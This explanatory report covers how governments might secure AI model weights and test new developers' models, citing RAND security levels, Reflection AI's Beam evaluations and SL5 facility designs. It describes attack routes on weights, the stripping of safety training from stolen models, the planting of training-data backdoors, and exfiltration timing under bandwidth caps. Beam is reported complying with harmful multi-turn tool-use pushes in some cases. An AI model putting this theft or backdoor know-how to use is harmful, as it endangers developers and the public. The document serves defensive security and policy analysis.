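# Government-provided weight security and safety testing for new AI developers

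## What would governments supply, and why do new AI developers need it?

A company building advanced AI models has to keep other people from stealing or corrupting them, and it has to find out before release whether they can do serious harm. Both jobs cost money, and customers do not directly pay for either. Governments could take over part of this work by running secure data centers where young companies train and store their models, and by testing the models for dangerous abilities free of charge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already offer free testing before release, though mostly for the largest firms. Secure hosting for newcomers is mainly a proposal.

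### What a thief gets

The models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust billions of them, a little at a time, until the model's output improves. The finished weights are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. According to the report, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parts, and computing power to run the model. A skilled thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and the computing power at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

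The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that offers its model only over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that anyone who holds stolen weights can remove that safety training. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

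RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to access a model's weights. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others require bribery, a planted employee or an armed break-in. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
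|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organizations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations, in most of their top-priority operations |

To set the requirements for each security level, the team estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, then assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically mount the attack it counters. The team judged eight of the 38 attacks probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones. A company moving from SL3 to SL4 or SL5 therefore has to add defenses it had no reason to have at SL3. The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than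 about the weak ones, so the requirements for the highest levels are the least certain.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, gives the most recent public estimate, which puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. It cites several lapses at Anthropic, including an April incident in which an unauthorized group reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. In May 2025, Thiergart judged that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few trying some SL4 measures and some companies well behind. This was an informed guess, since Thiergart co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, but the essay offers no audit to support its own figure either. If SL3 is about right, some of the richest companies in the world cannot count on keeping their weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and a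 newcomer with a smaller security staff would probably start at a lower level.

### What testers look for

Pre-deployment testing checks a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before release. Ability tests measure how much the model could help someone with bad intentions, such as by designing a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Safeguard tests check whether the model refuses to give such help, and how much pressure or trickery it takes to get around the refusal. A highly capable model with strong safeguards calls for a different response than a weak model with none.

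A refusal hides what a model can do, so testers measuring an ability prefer a version that does not refuse. Developers sometimes give versions with weakened guardrails to CAISI for this purpose, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. This requires some trust, since such a version is more dangerous than anything the company plans to sell.

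### A new entrant: Reflection AI

Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the New York company Reflection AI in March 2024. The company is new but well funded. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports a valuation of $25 billion, backing from the chipmaker Nvidia, and $7.3 billion in computing deals with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius. Its first model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download it. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection published the weights on October 16, 2026, under a permissive license.

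Reflection AI tested Beam itself and also hired outside testers. The ability tests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cover biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning the risk that a model acts in ways its operators cannot stop. Reflection rated the risk "Limited" in all four. For cyberattacks, it tested Beam on a series of hacking puzzles, and Beam did better than every other Western open model but worse than the best open models overall. Reflection also based its cyberattack rating on the arguments that Beam adds little to the tools attackers already have and that an open release helps defenders. Both arguments may well be right, but Reflection had an interest in releasing the model.

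The safeguard tests used 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 categories of harm. Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones. Reflection counted even a vague or partial answer to a harmful request as a failure. In a harder test, a simulated user started with a legitimate task and then pushed Beam, over as many as 15 turns, toward using its software tools for something harmful. Beam complied in 14.5% of cases. Two security firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, ran further tests before release.

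Reflection could afford all this. A company with a hundredth of its money would have had to leave some of it out. Such a company couldn't count on the US government to fill the gap either, because the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 leaves out open-weight models, according to Park in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. New developers may not mind, since free government testing can also delay a release. The forecasting company FutureSearch treated the exemption as good news for Reflection's schedule because it removed a possible obstacle to release.

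### What changes when the weights are public

A company like Reflection has a use for weight security until it releases a model. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

Safety tests can inform the decision to release a model's weights only if the weights are still secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that final evaluations were still under way when Reflection unveiled Beam on October 5. If those evaluations had found something alarming, the company could have withheld the weights, provided nobody had already copied them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model after release, but Reflection cannot recall the copies of Beam that other people have downloaded.

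Publishing a model's weights also changes which test results are most useful. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, Reflection released Beam with recipes for retraining it and tools for measuring how retraining affects its guardrails. A refusal rate of 88.9% therefore describes the model as released, and users can try to retrain it to refuse less. Any dangerous abilities come with every copy, and retraining may strengthen them, so tests of those abilities should count for more than refusal tests in decisions about open-weight models.

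Tampering is the other danger that remains when a model is published. Attackers who slip altered examples into the training data, or change the weights directly, could plant a flaw that appears only under conditions they chose, and everyone who downloads the model would inherit it. Beam's training gave attackers many opportunities to do this. Reflection rented its computing power from other companies, bought test conversations from three vendors, and in the last long phase of training saved a full 14.5-terabyte copy of the model and its training state every two steps. Some of Reflection's users would also be attractive targets. The company is to supply models to the US national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), and it has a similar partnership with the Department of War.

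RAND's scale is an imperfect guide here because it covers only theft. RAND deliberately left the poisoning of training data off its list of attacks. Many of the same defenses help against both, since someone who cannot reach the weights can neither copy nor change them, but a high SL rating does not prove that a model is free of sabotage.

### Why anyone wants more developers

Governments have three possible reasons to help newcomers into such a risky business. The first is concern about concentrated power; Reflection AI presents openness as a way to ensure that superintelligence is "not captured by a few". The second is national competition, since Chinese companies make most of the popular open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that the country's position will depend more on a broad and competitive ecosystem than on any one frontier model, though Nvidia also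 sells the chips and has money in Reflection. The third is safety, though this argument is unproven. If separate teams build separate models, the models may not all fail in the same way, so one hidden flaw would not hit every bank and hospital on the same day. How much protection this gives depends on how different the models are. Developers train on much of the same web text and borrow one another's methods, and Constantin reports that Beam, given web access, learned on its own to consult other AI models. Each additional developer is also one more place from which weights can leak, so people who want more developers have a particular reason to care about how well the small ones protect themselves.

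### Conditions, money and services in kind

A government can encourage new AI developers to be secure and well tested by attaching conditions to something they need. Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a stated security level. The developer then does the work and pays for it, but only if it wants the reward enough. Cost may be the only obstacle for a new developer. A security team and a set of tests cost about the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

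Thiergart also called for public funding of work toward SL4 and SL5, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that the US government contribute both money and technical expertise. Funding would cover the cost, but the developer would still have to find the specialists, design the defenses and get them running before the model is worth stealing. Reflection released Beam about two and a half years after its founding, which is not long to build a security organization that can hold off a foreign state.

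Support in kind means that the government supplies the service itself. Thiergart's example was to have intelligence agencies attack a developer's defenses to find weaknesses. Free testing, a government-run secure facility and staff on loan would also count. The developer gets a service instead of money, and in exchange lets the state, or someone working for it, get close to its most valuable property.

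The best reason to consider this form of help is that governments know about attack methods that companies don't. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. However large its grant, a company cannot buy defenses against methods that its suppliers have never heard of. An agency that has seen those methods could build protection against them into a facility, or test them on a developer's systems, without publishing how they work. According to Thiergart, companies can reach SL4 without coordinating with the government, but reaching SL5, the top level, will require the two to work together.

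## Are weight security and safety testing really public goods?

Economists expect markets to supply too little of a public good, so calling something a public good is already an argument for government action. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the infrastructure for testing frontier models as a public good, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats safety research as essentially one. The label fits much less well when a new developer needs a tester this month or a secure place to train its model.

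### Rivalry and excludability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* classifies goods by two criteria. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. National defense is a public good because it is neither, while a grain of rice is a private good because it is both. A film in a cinema is a club good, because many people can watch at once but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. In economics, whether something is a public good has little to do with who provides it.

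| What a government might supply | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test methods | Barely, though use wears them out | No | Public good |
| Published test results | No | No | Public good |
| A tester's time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Space in a secure facility | Yes, once demand exceeds the space | Yes | Club good while there is room, then private good |

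A hundred developers can run the same published set of hacking puzzles without getting in one another's way. But the puzzles end up in training data, and later models then score well on them without being better hackers, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Some testing methods should stay unpublished, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains hints about how to build one. Test results are public goods only if somebody publishes them. A hospital, a rival developer and a regulator can all read the same published report, but nobody else benefits if the tester shows it only to the developer.

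A tester who spends a week on one company's model cannot spend that week on another's. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes that public testing institutes set up programs to find and pay elite evaluators, whom the market may underpay for their value to society. Secure facilities are also limited, because a chip that is training one model is not available for another, but many developers can use the same facility design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction when it counts the idea of a steam engine, but not any particular steam engine, as a public good. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, asks governments and philanthropists to support open, well-documented software that lets employees use and retrain a model without being able to copy it. Such software would be more like the idea of a steam engine, because any number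 of new developers could start from it.

Developers have a reason not to pay for true public goods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people each value a good at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody provides the good. Two developers that could both use a shared set of tests are in much the same position.

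Testers' time and space in a facility are not public goods, since a supplier can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. Companies already sell testing, and Reflection AI used two security firms on Beam. The case for supplying these services free has to rest on externalities, which are effects on people outside the transaction. Locks, guards and servers are not public goods, but they can produce one. If a thief would use a stolen model to attack hospitals, every hospital is safer while the developer's defenses hold, and the developer cannot charge the hospitals for that safety.

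### Why companies may protect their weights too little

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, gives two reasons why those incentives are still not enough.

A company bears only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its model. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw and saves it for a war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Brundage adds that a breach might never hurt the company at all if the public doesn't find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A stolen model can produce harms of all three kinds.

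The other reason is racing, since a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals do not follow. According to Brundage, security hurts a company mainly by slowing its research, and less through the expense of staff and equipment. Restricting access to the weights leaves fewer employees able to work on them, and barring teams from discussing their methods means fewer people spot mistakes. When Brundage wrote, no leading company was more than a few months ahead, so none would have accepted a measure that halved its pace of research.

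The companies' policies support the racing argument. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what developers do about safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all left themselves room to weaken or withhold protections if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. OpenAI attached conditions, including that its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. Companies also cannot easily show one another how secure they are, so each may suspect the others of cutting corners even when none of them are.

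Neither argument implies that companies will do nothing. When Nevo wrote, DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and the leading developers have since reached roughly SL3 without any law requiring it. Strong security can also win customers, and AI Lab Watch notes that it might make a company the government's preferred partner. It may not have to slow research as much as companies fear, because, as Brundage points out, almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to the weights. A company could therefore restrict that access tightly without disrupting most of its work. The externality argument seems to apply to leading companies and imitators alike, but the racing argument is weaker where good security design avoids delaying research.

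By contrast, the harm to outsiders remains however well a company designs its security, and this is as true of newcomers as of leaders. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the same two forces in a model of three competing developers. The model concerns the speed of research, not weight security, and its inputs are illustrative. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest for the lead accounts for about 65% of the extra risk compared with a coordinated pace, and the externality accounts for the rest. If the chance is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. Both forces matter in either case, so a policy that deals with only one will leave a good part of the problem in place.

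### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of how much a firm should spend on security in 2002. A firm that spends nothing faces some probability *v* of a breach, which would cost it *L*. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S(z)*. The firm's expected net benefit is

(*v* − *S(z)*) × *L* − *z*

and it should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Because each dollar buys less protection than the one before, that point comes early. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, *vL*.

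Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added losses borne by others to their model, in a paper listed in the University of Maryland's *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). Society should count these losses, but a firm considers only its own. The best level of spending for society is therefore higher than the best level for the firm, by at most 37% of the loss that others can expect.

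An invented example shows how large the gap between the value to the firm and the value to society can be. A security measure costs $100 million and cuts the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. A theft would cost the firm $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The measure is worth only $50 million to the firm, so the firm will not buy it, even though it is worth $500 million to society as a whole, five times its cost.

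A grant of just over $50 million would persuade the firm to adopt the measure. A newcomer worth $200 million would need a larger grant. It cannot lose more than its total value, so the measure is worth at most $10 million to it, and the grant would have to exceed $90 million. Racing also increases the grant needed. Suppose the measure delays the original firm's release by a month, and rivals take $200 million of its profits as a result. The grant would then have to exceed $250 million, although most of those profits have only moved from one company to another.

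Real firms choose how much to spend on security, not just whether to buy one measure. In another invented case, a firm that spends nothing faces a 20% chance of theft, the first $20 million halves that chance, and further spending follows a Gordon-Loeb curve with shrinking returns. If a theft would cost the firm itself $1 billion, its best choice is to spend about $43 million, which leaves a 6.3% chance of theft. The best amount for society, which would lose the full $10 billion, is $180 million, which lowers the chance to 2%.

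Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a formula of the same form for accidents such as toxic output or bad advice. In Tsoy's model, a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value of its investment. But Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which make up much of the concern about stolen weights.

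The answer depends heavily on the loss to outsiders, which nobody has estimated well. If that loss in the first example were $500 million instead of $9 billion, the measure would be worth $75 million to society and nobody should buy it. The smooth curve is also doubtful at the top of RAND's scale. A developer with half of the defenses needed against top-priority state operations may stop hardly any of them. If so, small increases in spending achieve little until the developer can afford the whole set.

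### Why a service instead of cash or a rule?

The example seems to call for giving the developer money, which it could spend on whatever protection suits it best. Economists usually start by presuming that recipients do better with cash. In *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (2008), Janet Currie and Firouz Gahvari reviewed the reasons for providing goods or services instead, mainly in programs such as food aid, housing and medical care. They judged the leading explanation to be that taxpayers care about what recipients consume, not only about how well off recipients feel.

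That reasoning applies fairly well to AI developers. Taxpayers have an interest in keeping a developer's weights secure, but no particular interest in making the developer richer. A company that receives $50 million for security can cut its own security budget by the same amount and spend the savings on chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studied subsidies for computing power in a model where competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, subsidizing a developer that was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made the outcome less safe. Subsidizing the more productive developer was often better for safety than giving the same money to the others, which weakens the case for giving money to newcomers. Security testing by a team of government hackers is harder to divert to improving performance than money is.

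Currie and Gahvari also discuss self-targeting, the idea that a service attracts mainly the people who need it. Every company will apply for cash, but few will ask an intelligence agency to attack their defenses unless they want to find the weaknesses. Secure hosting would sort applicants less well, because it would also attract companies that mostly want access to scarce chips.

Developers given cash also cannot buy protection against attack methods that only governments know. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Commercial testers cannot reproduce some of those techniques. Governments may therefore have no choice between giving a grant and providing a service when the aim is to defend against the most capable states,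 although they do have that choice for ordinary security work and most testing.

A rule has an advantage over both because no domestic developer loses ground to the others by meeting a security level that all of them must meet. Another IFP essay, on building data centers in the United States, proposes getting a similar result with rewards like those Thiergart suggested, such as faster permits and help with energy financing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that reaching SL5 while staying competitive will take coordination across the industry. But a domestic rule doesn't bind foreign rivals, and inspectors have to be able to tell whether a company complies. A government that runs the facility itself has less need to rely on the developer's claims about its security.

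Rules are also hard on small companies. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and can drive the AI model's supplier out of the market. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes critics' warning that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms. A security rule with a large fixed cost could have that effect. If the government provided security and testing free to newcomers, it could keep the rule without shutting them out, so the case for such a service may be strongest when it accompanies a rule rather than replaces it.

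### Poor fit and displaced spending

A service can cost the government more than it is worth to the developer. Brundage warns against overestimating how similar AI systems are across companies, since each company has its own hardware, software and habits and will always need some security tools of its own. Some traditional security methods would do damage. Brundage thinks requiring a security clearance for everyone at a frontier company would not work, because so many critical staff are not US citizens. A service can also cover the wrong stage of development. The pilot facilities in Nevo's proposal would run finished models but not carry out the main phase of training, so they would not help a newcomer looking for somewhere to train. A developer could work around such problems if it received cash instead, but with a service it has to accept them or go without.

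The government may also end up paying for protection that the developer would have bought anyway. In the second invented example, suppose a free service halves the firm's starting chance of theft, from 20% to 10%. If the firm kept spending $43 million, the remaining chance would fall from 6.3% to 3.2%. But its own spending now prevents less loss, so it spends only about $25 million, and the chance falls only to 4.5%. The firm's cutback cancels about two-fifths of the improvement. Theft is still less likely than before, and the firm has $18 million more for other things.

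The effect of government-provided security and testing depends partly on what a developer does with the savings. In Gan's model, developers respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a different model and finds that racing remains a possible outcome even when safety progresses very quickly. Both models concern the pace of AI research, so the percentages do not apply to weight security. A similar effect might still occur if a developer that feels well protected trains a more dangerous model sooner.

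Government help should displace the least private spending where the developer would otherwise have bought little. A newcomer that cannot afford serious testing has hardly any testing budget to cut, and no developer can cut spending on defenses that only an intelligence agency knows how to build. The largest companies already have their own testing teams and can pay for outside help, so free testing is most likely to replace private spending when it goes to them. It can still give them things they could not buy, such as classified knowledge or a judgment from someone they do not pay. But most free testing now goes to the largest companies, and if the aim is to get more protection for each public dollar, that needs a justification other than financial need.

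## How would a government-hosted secure facility work?

A model is hard to protect from theft mainly because customers have to use it. Their questions and its answers travel over connections that a thief could also use. A secure facility therefore works largely by limiting what may cross its boundary, and most of these limits slow the developer down or restrict what it can do.

### Running a finished model

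RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that would be used only for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The facilities would protect the weights, the developer's algorithms and the customers' data from theft and tampering.

The design divides the system into zones. In a simple version, one set of machines would receive customers' requests, and a separate set would hold the weights. An attacker who broke into a request machine would control a computer that had never held any part of the model.

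RAND's design also uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a sensor at the other. Since nothing at the sensor's end can emit light, no software flaw can make data flow backward. A firewall offers weaker protection because it usually depends on software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can change what it lets through.

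Diodes are awkward to work with because most internet connections depend on the receiver confirming that data has arrived, and no confirmation can come back across a diode. The sender has to repeat enough data for the message to survive errors. A diode leading to the weights also doesn't block harmful content in requests, so something has to check each request before the model processes it. The model's answers need a way out, so at least one link has to point outward, and a thief would concentrate on that link.

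RAND wants formal verification of the protocols that carry data between zones. Engineers write down exactly what may pass, such as text messages below a certain length, and then prove mathematically that the design lets nothing else through. Unlike ordinary testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try, a proof covers every case, but only if the specification is right, and proofs become much harder as systems grow. RAND therefore favors purpose-built components with as few features as possible, and a method that runs from the first concept down to the circuits.

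The facility would have little connectivity, its software would stay fixed, and few people could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says these constraints limit its general use. They would be a problem for a new developer because many customers want models that browse the web, operate other companies' software and improve every few weeks.

According to RAND, proven technologies are enough to build such a facility today. That is plausible for the individual parts, since operators of military networks and power plants have used data diodes for years. It is less certain that the parts would work together at the scale of an AI data center, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping. RAND's study doesn't show that any agency plans to build such a facility. RAND began the study on its own initiative and funded it with its own income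 and donations.

### Capping what can leave

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader design that covers research and training as well as inference. The paper is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads. In its design, the machines that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no connection to the internet. The network also has no publicly accessible parts, so a newcomer that sells access to its model could not serve customers from it without changing the design.

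The draft routes each enclave's outgoing connection through hardware that limits how much data can leave per second, an approach that would also work at a facility with customers. The limit is a crude defense, but it still works when an attacker has beaten all the others undetected. It relies on the weights being far larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send.

Suppose a facility caps outgoing data at 1 megabit per second. Reflection AI's model Beam has 501 billion parameters and takes up about a terabyte if each needs two bytes. Copying it out would take three months if a thief used the whole connection, and 25 years if the thief hid the copy in 1% of the traffic. The same connection can carry about 20,000 words per second, enough for 500 customers who each receive 40 words per second. Serving half a million customers at once would require a cap a thousand times higher,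 which would let a thief copy out all of Beam in a little over two hours.

Small models get the least protection. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out a model with 20 billion parameters in under four days. Protection is therefore close to its weakest for a newcomer with a small model and many customers, and close to its strongest for an established company that uses its largest model mainly for internal research.

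Developers can make better use of a low cap by removing the model's working notes from its answers before they leave the enclave, or by combining results and sending only what people need, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. But no practical cap prevents distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains a cheaper imitation on them, because those answers are what customers pay for.

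### Buildings, chips and staff

The SL5 draft concentrates on requirements that take years to meet. The Task Force wants leading companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if the measures that take longest are already in place. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the Task Force, thinks that on the present path AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

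The building requirements draw on US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Each entrance has two sets of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Shielding blocks radio signals, because a nearby attacker can recover data from the faint emissions that computers give off. The racks that process the most sensitive models need a further shield that cuts the power of those emissions by a factor of ten billion. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. Adding all this to a finished data center would probably mean rebuilding much of it.

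Suitable chips may take even longer. The draft calls for AI chips that keep the weights secret even from the server housing the chips, with keys stored where the server cannot read them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement because part of their protection depends on the server's main processor. Commercial chipmakers also generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. A chipmaker has to include such features before it finalizes a design, so buyers have to ask for them years ahead.

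A new developer is unlikely to influence Nvidia's plans. Even large buyers have limited leverage because so few companies make the hardware, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). A government might have more leverage as a buyer and be better able to check where components come from. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage them from buying components from China.

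Staffing is the other requirement that takes a long time to meet. The draft sorts jobs into five levels by how close they bring someone to the weights. People at the highest level are interviewed, have their references checked, are screened again every 13 months and accept restrictions on later employment. Only they may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Private companies can't run the checks that governments use for security clearances, so the draft relies instead on a disclosure form and records that a company can lawfully obtain. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this is enough to protect against foreign intelligence services.

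These gaps are the best technical argument for a government host. A government can grant clearances and accredit the building. Its facility could also use encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency, which private companies can get only as government contractors. Under the private version of the standard, the company's own security chief certifies the building, and according to the draft, it is unclear how much assurance that gives.

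A newcomer might not need all of this. The draft is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, facing attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for one operation. A company whose model is a year behind the leaders is a less attractive target, and might be better off in an SL3 or SL4 facility that it could use for most of its work.

### Sharing a building

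A government facility would probably host several developers, who would have to trust the operator and one another. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) examined this problem in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, the US standards institute, that was open for public comment until September 2026. It divides a data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The management zone needs particular care because administrators there can restart servers, replace their basic software and control how they start up.

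Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which customers want their data kept private, model owners want their weights and algorithms protected, and the operator has to guard the data center against malicious code and attacks from its own tenants. Tenants can also harm one another. If the operator does not properly clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read the previous tenant's leftover data. A tenant can slow its neighbors down by hogging shared equipment, or learn their secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

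The main technical remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts data only inside a protected part of the processor. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains how this extends to AI chips. The weights stay encrypted as they move from the main processor to the AI chip, which decrypts them only in a region of its memory that administrators cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote a paper on designing such systems to keep both the model and customers' data confidential. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, notes that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommended the technology for SL4 and SL5 wherever it is available.

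Confidential computing reduces how much the parties have to trust one another, but it does not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Guo and Tomlinson recommend continuous checks on every user and device, detailed logs and human approval of critical actions, but they do not assign each duty to the operator or the tenant, so a contract would have to. The operator could reasonably be responsible for the building, the staff, the servers' basic software and the clearing of memory, and each developer for its own code and the employees it allows to approve changes. Their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, personnel and supply chains to separate work. It also acknowledges that AI data centers have no established security standards of their own.

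The simplest way to keep tenants apart is to give each one its own machines. That leaves chips idle whenever a tenant isn't using them, which raises the price.

### One company's stay

Larch, a hypothetical company of 80 people, has trained a model the size of Beam on rented chips and sells access to it. A government offers to run the model in a facility with separated zones, a cap on outgoing data, and confidential computing.

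Larch begins by encrypting the weights and keeping the only key. It can then send them over a network or carry them in on drives. A terabyte fits on a single drive, so transport takes a day or two. Setting up the software takes longer because Larch's programs probably depend on tools from its cloud provider, and the facility has to test and approve everything that will run alongside the weights. That could easily take weeks.

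Once the software is in place, the chips produce a signed record of their identity and the code they are running. Larch compares the record with what it approved. If they match, Larch sends the key to the protected part of the chips, and the facility's administrators never see it. This protects better against a dishonest administrator than against a dishonest government, since the government owns the building and today's chips may not withstand a determined physical attack.

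Larch and the facility could instead split the key, so that unlocking the weights requires an approved person from each side. This would prevent a single corrupt employee from stealing the weights, but it would also let either side stop the other from unlocking them. Whatever the arrangement, Larch has to delete or lock away every other usable copy, including those its cloud provider holds. Otherwise a thief could take the weights from somewhere less secure.

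The restrictions would affect Larch most during updates. In an ordinary cloud, an engineer can fix a fault and have the new version running the same afternoon, but in the facility a fix might take days. The new files wait in an isolated area while automated tools scan them, and a person reviews anything suspicious. Larch signs the new weights with its own key, the facility adds its signature to the code, and two people approve the installation.

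The delay also affects safety. If users discover a trick that makes the model give dangerous instructions, Larch wants to block it within hours. The company could keep a simple filter outside the weight zone, where changes need less review, and use the slow procedure only for changes to the model.

For customer queries, each customer's software agrees on a temporary key with the protected hardware, so the facility's staff see only encrypted traffic. Someone still has to watch for abuse, and Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging both queries and answers so that the operator can detect attempts to copy a model by distillation. Larch could run the monitoring inside the protected hardware and let only alerts out, but then it would have to decide who may read the conversation that triggered an alert. The security checks add some delay to each answer. The larger drawbacks are that the cap limits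 how many customers Larch can serve and that the model cannot freely browse the web or operate customers' software for them.

Suppose Larch decides to leave after a year. Copying the latest weights out through the capped connection would take three months, so the facility writes the encrypted weights to a drive, and two people approve its release. Larch holds the key to the drive. Larch can avoid this step if it has kept its own encrypted copy of each version in a vault elsewhere.

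Larch also wants to be sure that nothing stays behind. The facility destroys the working key in the chips, which makes any encrypted leftovers useless, and clears the chips' memory. Larch can watch this happen, but nobody can prove that the weights or the key weren't copied earlier. Larch then needs another host, and it will have to accept less security unless a second facility offers the same level of protection.

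### Why training is harder to host

Larch's stay was manageable because its model was finished. A facility with fixed software is poorly suited to a company that is still training a model, because its researchers keep changing the code in response to results. The SL5 draft allows training inside weight enclaves but bans interactive coding there, so every change would have to pass testing and be signed before it ran. Experiments that do not need the protected weights could run elsewhere on the internal network under looser rules.

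Training is also harder to monitor. Thousands of chips exchange partial results many times a minute, and nearly all of this traffic stays inside the building, whereas conventional security tools inspect data as it enters or leaves. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks connecting AI chips have no comparable inspection points, and that the traffic may move too fast to monitor all of it. Stopping a run to investigate a suspected intrusion is also expensive, because it leaves all those chips idle.

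The developer also has to save checkpoints regularly so that it can restart training after a fault, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single failure can halt a run lasting several weeks. When a server fails during inference, the operator can send its queries to another one. During training, technicians may have to bring in replacement parts quickly, and escorts, paired staff and hardware inspections could slow them down.

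Large amounts of outside data also have to enter the facility, and some of it may be poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated adversary, but they still want companies to isolate all outside data until it has been screened. A new developer in a facility with this rule would have to wait for the screening, and the data could still be poisoned afterward.

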